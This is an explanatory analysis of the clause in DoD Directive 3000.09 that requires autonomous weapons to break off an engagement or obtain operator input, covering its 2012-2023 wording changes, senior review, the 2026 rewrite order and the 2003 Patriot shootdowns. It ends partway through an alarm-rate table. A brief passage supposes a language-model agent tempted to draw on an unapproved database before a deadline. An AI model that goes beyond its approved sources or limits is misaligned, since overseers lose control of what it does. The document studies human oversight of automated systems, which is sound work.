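# Rules that autonomous weapons must end an engagement or obtain operator input, and their application to language-model agents

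## What the rule says and the terms it uses

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the United States military's policy on weapons that can carry out part of an attack without a person steering them. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and replaced that text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January 2023. The White House ordered a further update in a 2026 memorandum. The directive applies to the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons throughout the department, and to both lethal and non-lethal force.

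Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) requires the department to have good grounds for confidence that such a weapon will finish its attacks within the time, area and other conditions its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do that, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator before continuing.

### The four parts of the clause

The clause first requires a weapon to complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". The directive does not list these other constraints, so an altitude limit, a type of target or a ban on attacking in fog could each count if it mattered to the mission.

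The constraints must be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If an operator enters the wrong coordinates and the weapon stays within the area they define, the weapon still fails this clause on the natural reading, because nobody intended an attack there. The directive has no provision for cases where the commander's and operator's intentions differ.

The requirement applies "If unable to do so", where "do so" means complete the engagement within the constraints. The rule does not specify who or what must determine that this is impossible, or how certain they must be.

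When the trigger applies, the systems will "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Either response satisfies the clause, which does not rank one above the other. An unanswered request does not count as operator input, and the word "before" means that a system cannot continue the engagement while it waits for an answer.

In the directive, these sentences are part of a list of ways weapons should behave. Hardware and software checks, realistic trials, training, doctrine and tactics should together give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave in those ways. The clause is therefore mainly a standard that the people who build, test and approve a weapon must meet before anyone fires it. Crews, rather than software, can also do some of the work of meeting it. The directive allows this for certain homing missiles, whose users rely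 on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, an approval by high Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Paragraph 4.1.c.(2) repeats the clause almost word for word for these weapons. Before development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design meets it. The checklist for approval before fielding does not include this requirement. At that stage the officials rely on the results of the general trials.

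### A worked example

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors pick up a target, then dives into the target. Suppose a unit launches one to attack air-defence radars inside a 5-by-4-kilometre box for 40 minutes. At minute 38, the munition detects something near the edge of the box that may be a radar.

The munition may attack only air-defence radars, within an area of 20 square kilometres and a period of 40 minutes. Its software stores these limits but not the reasons for them. Perhaps friendly aircraft will enter the area at minute 40, or a village begins just past the eastern edge. Whether the rule is triggered depends on whether the dive can end within the remaining two minutes, whether the object is inside the area, and whether it is a radar. If the rule is triggered, the munition can abandon the attack or ask its operator, but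 an answer that takes three minutes will arrive after the time limit.

### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself during the final approach, as long as the operator still chooses the targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, likens the category to today's precision-guided weapons. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, a pilot picks the aircraft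 and the missile homes in on it.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such weapons existed before the debate about them began. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s and that arguably meets this definition. The munition in the worked example closely resembles the Harpy.

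Operator-supervised systems are autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets unaided but let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. Horowitz explains that a sailor normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track. The Phalanx needs no senior review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks. An operator's ability to stop the weapon would not be enough to satisfy the clause, which concerns what the weapon itself does when it cannot keep within its limits.

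Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The glossary gives the examples of a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It excludes a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank. Just Security infers from the repeated word "particular" that a category as broad as "any armored vehicle" might be too loose. Under the glossary's definition, the munition over the box is an autonomous weapon because its operator chose a class (air-defence radars) and a place to look. If the operator had marked three known radars on a map and the munition had been set to attack only those, the same hardware would have been semi-autonomous.

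The same article describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one as members of the original group.

Company policy and military procedure can also change how a weapon is classified. Anduril, an American defence company, builds the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

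The clause applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so it covers a guided missile that loses its chosen target and drifts towards another, as well as the radar-hunting munition. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive as a whole also covers both kinds of system. The classification does matter for senior review, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

### Operator and engagement

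The glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Human Rights Watch observed that the drafters in 2023 removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so operator input under the clause must come from a human. A second computer that automatically approves requests cannot supply it.

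The directive doesn't define "engagement", although the clause uses the word three times. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as either an attack against an air or missile threat or a tactical conflict, usually between smaller manoeuvre units. Neither definition fits a munition that dives at a radar on the ground. The dictionary's definition of the verb "engage", "to bring the enemy under fire", is closer. The clause makes sense if "engagement" means the use of a weapon against a target, from the decision to attack until the weapon takes effect.

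The directive's terms support this reading, because they define target selection separately from engagement, as the identification of a target or group of targets "for engagement". By that definition, the munition's first 37 minutes of searching are not yet an engagement, and the clause governs the attack that might begin at minute 38.

### What the clause does not require

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not contain the phrase "in the loop", although Pentagon officials and outside commentators often speak of an American rule that a human must be "in the loop" whenever a weapon uses force. Horowitz calls this rule a myth and writes that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. He is defending his own office's work and wants the armed forces to adopt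 autonomy faster, but the directive's text supports him.

That judgment can come well before the strike. The Congressional Research Service describes it as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Service's primer, that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the kind of warfare, and can differ even between functions of a single system.

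Horowitz gives the example of a future missile in an air battle where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. Its software then searches for a target and attacks it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz considers the two human decisions before launch enough. He does not apply the clause to this example, but under it, a missile that cannot receive operator input would have to terminate the engagement if it became unable to keep within its constraints.

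The clause also does not leave it to the machine to judge what its commander would want. "Commander's intent" is a term of joint doctrine, the shared guidance on how US forces fight. The Department of Defense dictionary defines it as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired end state, the conditions that define success. It focuses the staff and helps subordinate commanders achieve the desired results without new orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". This wording is from the November 2021 edition; the Joint Chiefs of Staff have since published one dated December 2025. The Joint Chiefs describe joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount.

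Commander's intent and the clause both apply when the plan no longer fits the situation. Commander's intent lets a subordinate improvise. A lieutenant who knows that the purpose is to clear a path for aircraft might attack a radar 200 metres outside the assigned area, and might be right to do so. But the clause requires a weapon in that position to end the engagement or obtain operator input.

The grammar supports this narrow reading but does not quite prove it. In the 2023 sentence, "consistent with commander and operator intentions" follows a long list and could modify either the constraints or the engagement as a whole. In the 2012 Department of Defense text, the same phrase came directly after "timeframe". People seem to have been meant to turn their intentions into limits beforehand, which the weapon would then keep to. The 2023 glossary uses the words "commander's intent" in its definition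 of an unintended engagement, as one of the measures for people to use in assessing whether collateral damage was unacceptable.

The phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" weakens this reading because it is broad and the directive does not specify how precise a constraint must be. A commander could order a weapon to attack only while the attack still helps the river crossing. That order has the form of a constraint, but a system could apply it only by working out what the crossing needs.

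### Language-model agents

Language-model agents normally have limits of that looser kind. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. In an agent, other software connects the model to tools such as databases, messaging systems or other programs. A user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the model writes a first step. The software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which writes the next one. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

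Scale AI, an American company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which such agents would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and present courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where this use would fall in the Pentagon's categories. Much of it would fall outside the directive, which excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. An agent could still face the situation described in the clause. For example, an officer might tell an agent to update a list of radar sites before a two o'clock briefing, using only sources that the intelligence staff has approved. At five minutes to two, one site is missing from every approved source but appears in another database that the agent can open.

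## How the wording changed from 2012 to 2026

The original clause was shorter and limited only the time frame of engagements. The Department of Defense issued it on 21 November 2012 as paragraph 4.a.(1)(b) of the first directive. According to Human Rights Watch, the department reissued that directive in 2017 without substantive change, so the wording lasted until the January 2023 rewrite.

| Part of the clause | 2012 | 2023 |
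|---|---|---|
| What trials and training must do | "ensure" | "provide sufficient confidence" |
| Limits on the engagement | "in a timeframe" | "within a timeframe and geographic area", and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" |
| Source of the limits | "commander and operator intentions" | the same |
| Breaking off | "terminate engagements" | "terminate the engagement" |
| Asking | "seek additional human operator input" | "obtain additional operator input" |

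Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that one of its aims was clearer language, Breaking Defense reported. This describes the directive as a whole fairly, but the changes to this paragraph affect what a weapon must do.

### Limits on area and other conditions

The 2012 clause applied only when a weapon could not finish an engagement in time. Suppose the munition in the worked example finds a truck-mounted radar at minute 20, follows it across the eastern edge of the box and hits it at minute 25. The attack ends within the 40 minutes, so the 2012 clause would not have required the munition to stop or seek operator input, though orders or the law of war might still have forbidden the attack. The 2023 clause requires the munition to stop or seek operator input because it cannot complete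 the attack inside the box.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a line-by-line commentary on the new text, he concluded that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch criticised much of the revision but welcomed the added limits.

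Scharre's conclusion is correct, but the clause sets no maximum time or area. A commander who wanted a weapon to search a whole sea for a week would still have set both limits. The clause excludes weapons that have no such limits or cannot keep to them.

### "Seek" and "obtain"

Seeking input only means asking for it. A munition that asked its operator for input at minute 38 and dived ten seconds later without an answer would arguably have met the 2012 wording. The drafters probably did not intend this, because asking serves no purpose if the weapon can continue without a reply. "Obtain" makes clear that the weapon must receive an answer, even if a broken radio link lets it send requests but not receive replies.

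Neither Scharre nor Human Rights Watch discusses the change of verb. Scharre said he would comment only on the most significant changes, and his note on this paragraph is about the new limits. The change fits Horowitz's description of the revision as a clarification, but it closed a gap in the earlier wording. The revision also dropped the word "human" from the clause, which did not change who may give the input.

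The 2023 version also puts the duty to stop or ask in its own sentence, which says that "the systems will terminate the engagement" or obtain operator input. In 2012, the duty was part of a single sentence about what testing and training would ensure. The new sentence and the one about staying within limits belong to the same item in a list introduced by "sufficient confidence", so that standard probably applies to both. A strict reader could still conclude that it applies only to a weapon's ability to stay within limits, and that the duty to stop or ask is absolute.

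### "Ensure" and "sufficient confidence"

Scharre called "provide sufficient confidence" a "softer requirement" than "ensure", and Human Rights Watch also considered it weaker. The phrase appears six times in the 2023 directive and never in the 2012 one. Most of the other uses concern monitoring meant to show when changes to the weapon or the battlefield call for new trials.

A reasonable argument for the softer wording is that trials cover a limited number of situations, so no test programme could "ensure" what a weapon will do in every battle, as the old wording required. But under the new phrase somebody must decide how much confidence is enough, and the directive gives no figure.

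Human Rights Watch also objected that the 2023 wording suggests a weapon will be sufficiently robust as long as the department carries out the listed measures. However, the 2012 sentence had the same structure, and its statement that "these measures will ensure" the desired behaviour was an even stronger claim about what testing achieves.

Section 3 of the Department of Defense's 2023 text, which sets out how the department must test weapons, still opens with the word "ensure". Its first sentence says weapons should function as anticipated and be robust enough to minimise failures. In the policy list, the clause on ending an engagement or obtaining operator input comes between these two goals, but the testing section's opening sentence omits it, as did the matching part of the 2012 directive. Weapons must still go through trials that support confidence that they will comply with the clause,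 but neither version of the testing section names stopping or asking the operator as a behaviour to test.

In the 2023 glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. It does not mean "never engaging targets". A munition that abandoned every attack would never break the clause, but it would be useless, and the definition shows that the department does not want such a weapon.

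### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as missiles on a remotely piloted drone. Paragraph 4.c.(1) required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon would attack only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected.

This rule does not reappear in 2023. The newer directive mentions degraded communications only in its glossary, as one possible cause of failure.

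Removing the 2012 rule had less practical effect than the change in wording suggests. The rule was a condition for avoiding senior review, and officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. The 2023 directive reaches a similar result through its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which applies whether or not the weapon can communicate with its operator. A drone designed to choose targets after it loses contact has an autonomous mode, and Scharre points out that the new text requires review of weapons with such a mode. Some defensive and non-lethal systems remain exempt.

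The clause does not fully replace the old rule either. If a drone loses contact in the middle of its area with 20 minutes left, it may still be able to meet every constraint. The clause then does not require it to stop, unless the operator's choice of target is itself a constraint.

### Where officials check the clause

The clause also covers weapons that are exempt from senior review, but senior officials verify it only in that review, at the first of its two stages, before formal development. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B in major purchasing programmes, and after an early design review in others. At this first review stage, the officials judge plans and perhaps prototypes, and they verify that the system "is designed to" keep within its limits.

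Before officials approve a finished weapon for fielding, paragraph 4.1.d requires them to check its controls, the training of its crews, its protection against hacking, its legality and its performance in realistic conditions. Trials must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. As in 2012, the list has no separate item on whether the weapon ends an engagement or obtains operator input.

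A munition that regularly flew past its boundary should do badly on realistic performance, so the omission does not make such a weapon acceptable. But the list does not require officials to request evidence that the munition stays within its boundary. On the panel for the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, who verified the design.

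The armed services and the Pentagon's director of operational testing are responsible for checking weapons that are exempt from senior review. The services must test them in line with paragraph 1.2.a.(1), which contains the requirement to end an engagement or obtain operator input, and may support only weapons that meet the directive's standards.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions from senior approval. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on US Navy warships, which has highly automated modes. Putting a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel to defend that vessel used to require senior approval and no longer does. The clause still applies to the vessel, but no senior official has to verify compliance.

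Other changes in 2023 made it harder to avoid review. Officials must now document their reasons for treating a weapon as exempt. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A software update that rewrote how a munition decides to abandon an attack might require a new review.

Under paragraph 4.2, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers the requirements of Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which set up the review, but not paragraph 1.2.a. If the deputy secretary waived review of the munition during a war, the unit could receive it without senior officials reviewing its design, but the department would still need sufficient confidence that the munition would end the engagement or obtain operator input.

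Scharre noticed that a waiver has become easier to request. The 2012 directive named three officials joined by "and", whereas the 2023 directive lists four joined by "or", so any one of them can now request it. Under the 2012 directive, a waiver also could not remove the legal review. The 2023 paragraph on waivers omits this exception, but paragraph 2.9.c separately requires a legal review, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph.

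### What is known of reviews in practice

There is very little public evidence of how officials have applied these rules. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. A Congressional Research Service report from the same year also identified none. At a briefing on 30 January 2023, a defence official told campaigners that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive, but would not discuss individual systems.

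The department has remained "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. It may have conducted reviews since 2019 without announcing them. No public record shows officials approving or rejecting a design because of the clause.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's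 guidelines on responsible AI.

Those guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey did not cover senior review or whether weapons stop. But the directive requires monitoring for any weapon that goes through senior review, so uncertainty about monitoring suggests that the department might have trouble detecting a weapon that had begun to operate outside its limits.

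### The order of June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive to keep pace with AI.

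The memorandum does not mention the clause, and its general policy could support either keeping or weakening it. One passage calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, while another requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A new directive could satisfy the memorandum's definitions of controllability and robustness without including the clause. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct a system, not that the system stops by itself at a limit. Robustness includes performing well "outside intended operating conditions", which may only mean that a sensor still works in fog. If the commander has forbidden attacks in fog, the clause requires the weapon to stop or ask the operator, however well the sensor works.

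The Pentagon was already planning for more autonomy. In April it revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets but did not publish the text. Bloomberg reviewed the document. Its report, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quoted a passage in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

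Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the speed of the rewrite in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego (2026) wrote that the existing directive ensures that weapons "are geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination". Both descriptions match parts of the clause. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians to get the host country to close its bases or airspace to US forces.

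Gallego sent a letter with six questions about friendly fire, foreign manipulation, harm to civilians and what allies had been told, and asked for answers by 26 June. He did not ask directly whether the new directive would keep the duty to end an engagement or obtain operator input. A week after he sent the letter, he had received no reply, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

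Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that his team had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. That gives some protection, since commanders do not want weapons that behave unpredictably. But a reliable weapon can still lack a way to stop. If nobody had programmed a munition that hits radars 99 times out of 100 to stay inside its assigned area, it would hit radars outside that area just as reliably.

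A Pentagon official told the same outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and the statement does not indicate what the department planned to change.

### The Senate's bill

Horowitz saw more value in a law that made humans central to decisions about force. The Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, would partly do this. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The wording is close to the directive's, and the bill does not define what such judgment would involve.

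The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The department would have to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. These reports could reveal cases in which a weapon continued when it should have stopped, which the public currently has no way to learn about. NOTUS does not mention any provision writing the clause itself into law.

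The bill had not become law by early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, reported that both chambers of Congress still had to agree on and pass a final version. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected the bill to be settled together with the military's budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before then, the new one will have to start with a new bill.

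### Whether a new directive exists

News and web searches on 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no reissued directive. The latest explicit description of its status came from Just Security, which called the update "pending" on 24 July. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, described the Pentagon's plans for a new headquarters to run its drone forces but did not mention a revised directive.

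The department may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it. The president's memorandum does not require publication. The January 2023 wording remains the latest public version of the clause, and nothing public shows whether the department intends to keep it.

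## When a system counts as unable to meet its constraints

The duty to stop or ask applies "If unable to do so". That phrase could describe a weapon that has already broken a constraint, one that is on course to break one, or one whose software cannot determine whether it can keep within its constraints. The phrase fits the first two situations well, but it fits the third only if read more broadly.

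### Broken constraints, predicted breaches and doubt

If the munition over the box starts its dive late and the 40-minute limit passes before impact, it can no longer complete the engagement in time, which counts as inability on any reading of the clause. But breaking a constraint does not always make the munition unable to meet it. Wind might carry the munition 50 metres past the eastern edge while it is still circling, and it could fly back and attack a radar inside the box. It can still complete an engagement within the area, so the clause does not require it to stop.

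A predicted breach must also count, because "unable" describes what a weapon can do rather than what it has done, and the weapon has to react "before continuing the engagement". If only actual breaches counted, the limit on targets would be useless. The munition breaks that limit only when it hits something other than an air-defence radar, and by then the engagement is over. How probable a breach should be before the weapon reacts depends on how harmful it would be to miss a breach or to react needlessly.

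The rule is harder to apply when the software is uncertain about the target. Suppose that at minute 38 it gives the object a 60% chance of being an air-defence radar. If the object is one, the munition is able to complete the engagement properly, even though its software cannot establish this. On a literal reading, "unable" refers to a fact about the weapon and its surroundings, regardless of what the software has established. The Department of Defense glossary defines a failure as including an "actual or perceived degradation" of a system's functions. The drafters therefore had language for perceived problems, but the clause has no similar phrase. Sensors always leave some doubt, so a weapon that treated all doubt as inability would never attack anything.

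One argument on the other side is that a commander who limits an attack to air-defence radars normally means that the weapon should attack what it has identified as one. A munition that dives at an unidentified object and hits a radar by luck has not done what the commander intended. A second argument is stronger because it uses the directive's own standard of sufficient confidence. The department cannot have sufficient confidence in a weapon that attacks when there is a 60% chance that the object is a radar, since about four in ten such attacks would hit something else.

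The clause therefore clearly covers predicted breaches and existing breaches that the weapon cannot correct. It clearly covers doubt about compliance only if the commander or the designers included a required level of certainty in the constraint, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that the software scores above 95%. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a weapon may continue when compliance is in doubt. The department could settle this by adding words such as "or unable to determine whether they can do so" to the trigger.

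### Constraints a machine can measure and constraints it must interpret

How often a weapon will be unable to determine whether it meets a constraint depends on the kind of constraint. The munition can compare a clock with a time limit and its coordinates with the corners of the box. It has no instrument for determining whether an attack still serves the purpose of the mission, or whether it would break the law of war by causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The table applies each condition to the munition, assuming the attack is meant to let friendly aircraft pass.

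| Constraint | Broken | Breach predicted | In doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | The clock passes 40 before impact | A 30-second dive would start 15 seconds before the limit | The clock fails |
| The 5-by-4-kilometre box | The dive crosses the edge | The target is on a truck driving towards the edge | Jamming blocks satellite navigation |
| Air-defence radars only | The munition hits a weather radar | The camera shows a weather station below | The signal fits both kinds of radar |
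| No excessive harm to civilians | The blast kills a busload of people | A bus stops beside the radar | The munition has no data on who is nearby |
| Helping the aircraft to pass | The strike comes after the aircraft have turned back | The commander is about to cancel the flight | The munition has no news of the aircraft |

A machine may measure a constraint incorrectly. The munition's software can detect when jamming leaves it without a position, but spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false navigation signals, gives it a wrong position that looks normal. Identifying the type of target also requires interpretation, because the software measures a signal and must then infer what kind of machine sent it.

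In the last two rows, the munition would usually be unable to detect the events under "broken" and "breach predicted", so in almost every engagement it would be unable to determine whether it could meet these constraints. If that uncertainty counted as inability, the munition would need operator input before almost every attack; otherwise, these constraints would almost never stop it.

People can replace such constraints with measurable ones. For example, the unit might forbid attacks within 200 metres of the village as a stand-in for the rule against excessive harm. The munition can apply this substitute, but it gives a definite answer, which may be wrong, in cases that would otherwise be uncertain. If a bus stops beside a radar in an open field more than 200 metres from the village, the distance rule permits the attack even if the harm to the passengers would be excessive.

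Drones sent to attack a tank formation that has since scattered could depart from their order even while staying within their time limit and assigned area. According to Just Security, hunting the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target.

The language-model agent preparing a list of radar sites also has both kinds of constraint. Ordinary software can check the two o'clock deadline and the list of approved sources. If the officer had asked for "reliable" sources instead, the result would depend on whether the model noticed that the order was unclear.

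### Errors that the system does not detect

The trigger has a weakness that better wording would not remove. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A weapon ends an engagement or asks its operator because of a constraint only if its software, or a person watching, registers that it cannot keep within that constraint.
2. When the software is confidently wrong, it registers the opposite. The object scores 99% as an air-defence radar, inside the box, with time to spare.
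3. So unless a person notices the error, the weapon continues, and the clause gives no protection.

The clause still formally applies. If the object is a weather radar, the munition is in fact unable to complete the engagement as intended, and it violates the clause by diving. The violation may matter to an investigator afterwards, but the clause does not prevent the dive.

The second premise is easier to challenge, because a second check can contradict the first. For example, a camera might show a weather station where the radio signal suggested a missile battery. The second check helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first, so a person who sees only the computer's classification is a weak check.

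### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. Both cases predate the directive, but they are examples of a system making a confident error in combat.

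The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The criteria were meant to fit the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery also sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

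Neither the software nor the crew detected an inability to engage the right target or any other reason to pause. The track met every criterion, and the crew followed their rules for self-defence. US Central Command's investigation also concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry considered the criteria much too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's path was changing. Waiting would therefore probably have saved two lives.

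The Tornado's crew faced a similar problem. The equipment that should have answered the challenge had a fault, probably a loss of power, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home with broken identification equipment, but as the UK Ministry of Defence noted, the crew could have used them only if they had known it was broken. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended changing the cockpit warning so that it appeared for every kind of failure.

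On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot. Accounts differ. In Hawley's account (*Patriot Wars*, 2017), commanders had put launchers on standby after the first accident so that people could take a second look before firing. Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

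The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which the command centre ordered the launch. Two batteries and the centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and their agreement made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were right. Hawley's account deserves weight because he is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the accidents. However, the public evidence does not establish who or what launched the missiles. In both versions, people had a chance to intervene and the system's information misled them.

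The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator control. More control would help only if operators also had better information, which is why the board also criticised the weak links between Patriot batteries and other air-defence systems. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct data link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

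### Whether testing and robustness cover the gap

A defender of the directive can reply that the drafters never meant the clause to deal with confident errors alone. The clause appears between two broader goals, that weapons work as anticipated, even against enemy countermeasures, and that they be robust. The glossary lists spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Elsewhere the Department of Defense requires the armed services to design AI that resists spoofing and to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" in trials. On this view, the clause handles the problems a weapon detects, while good design and testing make undetected problems rare.

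This is a fair reading of the directive, and the Tornado case partly supports it. If testers had flown friendly aircraft past a Patriot battery with their identification equipment silent, they could have discovered that the classification criteria were too broad. Narrower criteria might have prevented the accident without any rule about stopping.

Testing, however, deals with how often errors occur, while the clause is supposed to take effect during a single engagement. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* makes a related distinction between reliability, which measures how often a system fails, and predictability, which concerns what it will do in a particular circumstance. Trials might show that the munition correctly identifies 998 radars out of 1,000, but they would not show in advance which two it would get wrong, and the results would not stop it from diving in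 those two cases.

People also have to act on what tests find. The identification system that failed to protect allied aircraft in 2003 had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that these results had never led to a proper repair. Hawley reports that operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incidents that later occurred in Iraq. Such incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades after 2003, especially when events departed from the script. He calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

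*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, argues that accidents become more likely when operators can comment only during final testing, because by then it is too late to change the basic design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, likewise treats brittleness as a design problem that operators cannot fix, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Certification at that stage would reveal design choices early, but it could not include evidence from a finished weapon in realistic conditions.

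Another duty, in paragraph 1.2.f.(5), comes closer to covering the gap. It requires AI in weapons to be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and people to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. These abilities matter during an operation as well as before it, but both depend on the software or a person detecting that something is wrong, so a confident error can go undetected here too. The other duties can reduce the number of confident errors, which is valuable, but they cannot guarantee that a weapon will stop while making one.

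### How many alarms would be needless

Engineers could try to make more errors detectable by adding a detector, which is software that looks for signs that an engagement is departing from what the commander and operator intended. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 engagements depart from intent, and that the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
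|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from intent | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
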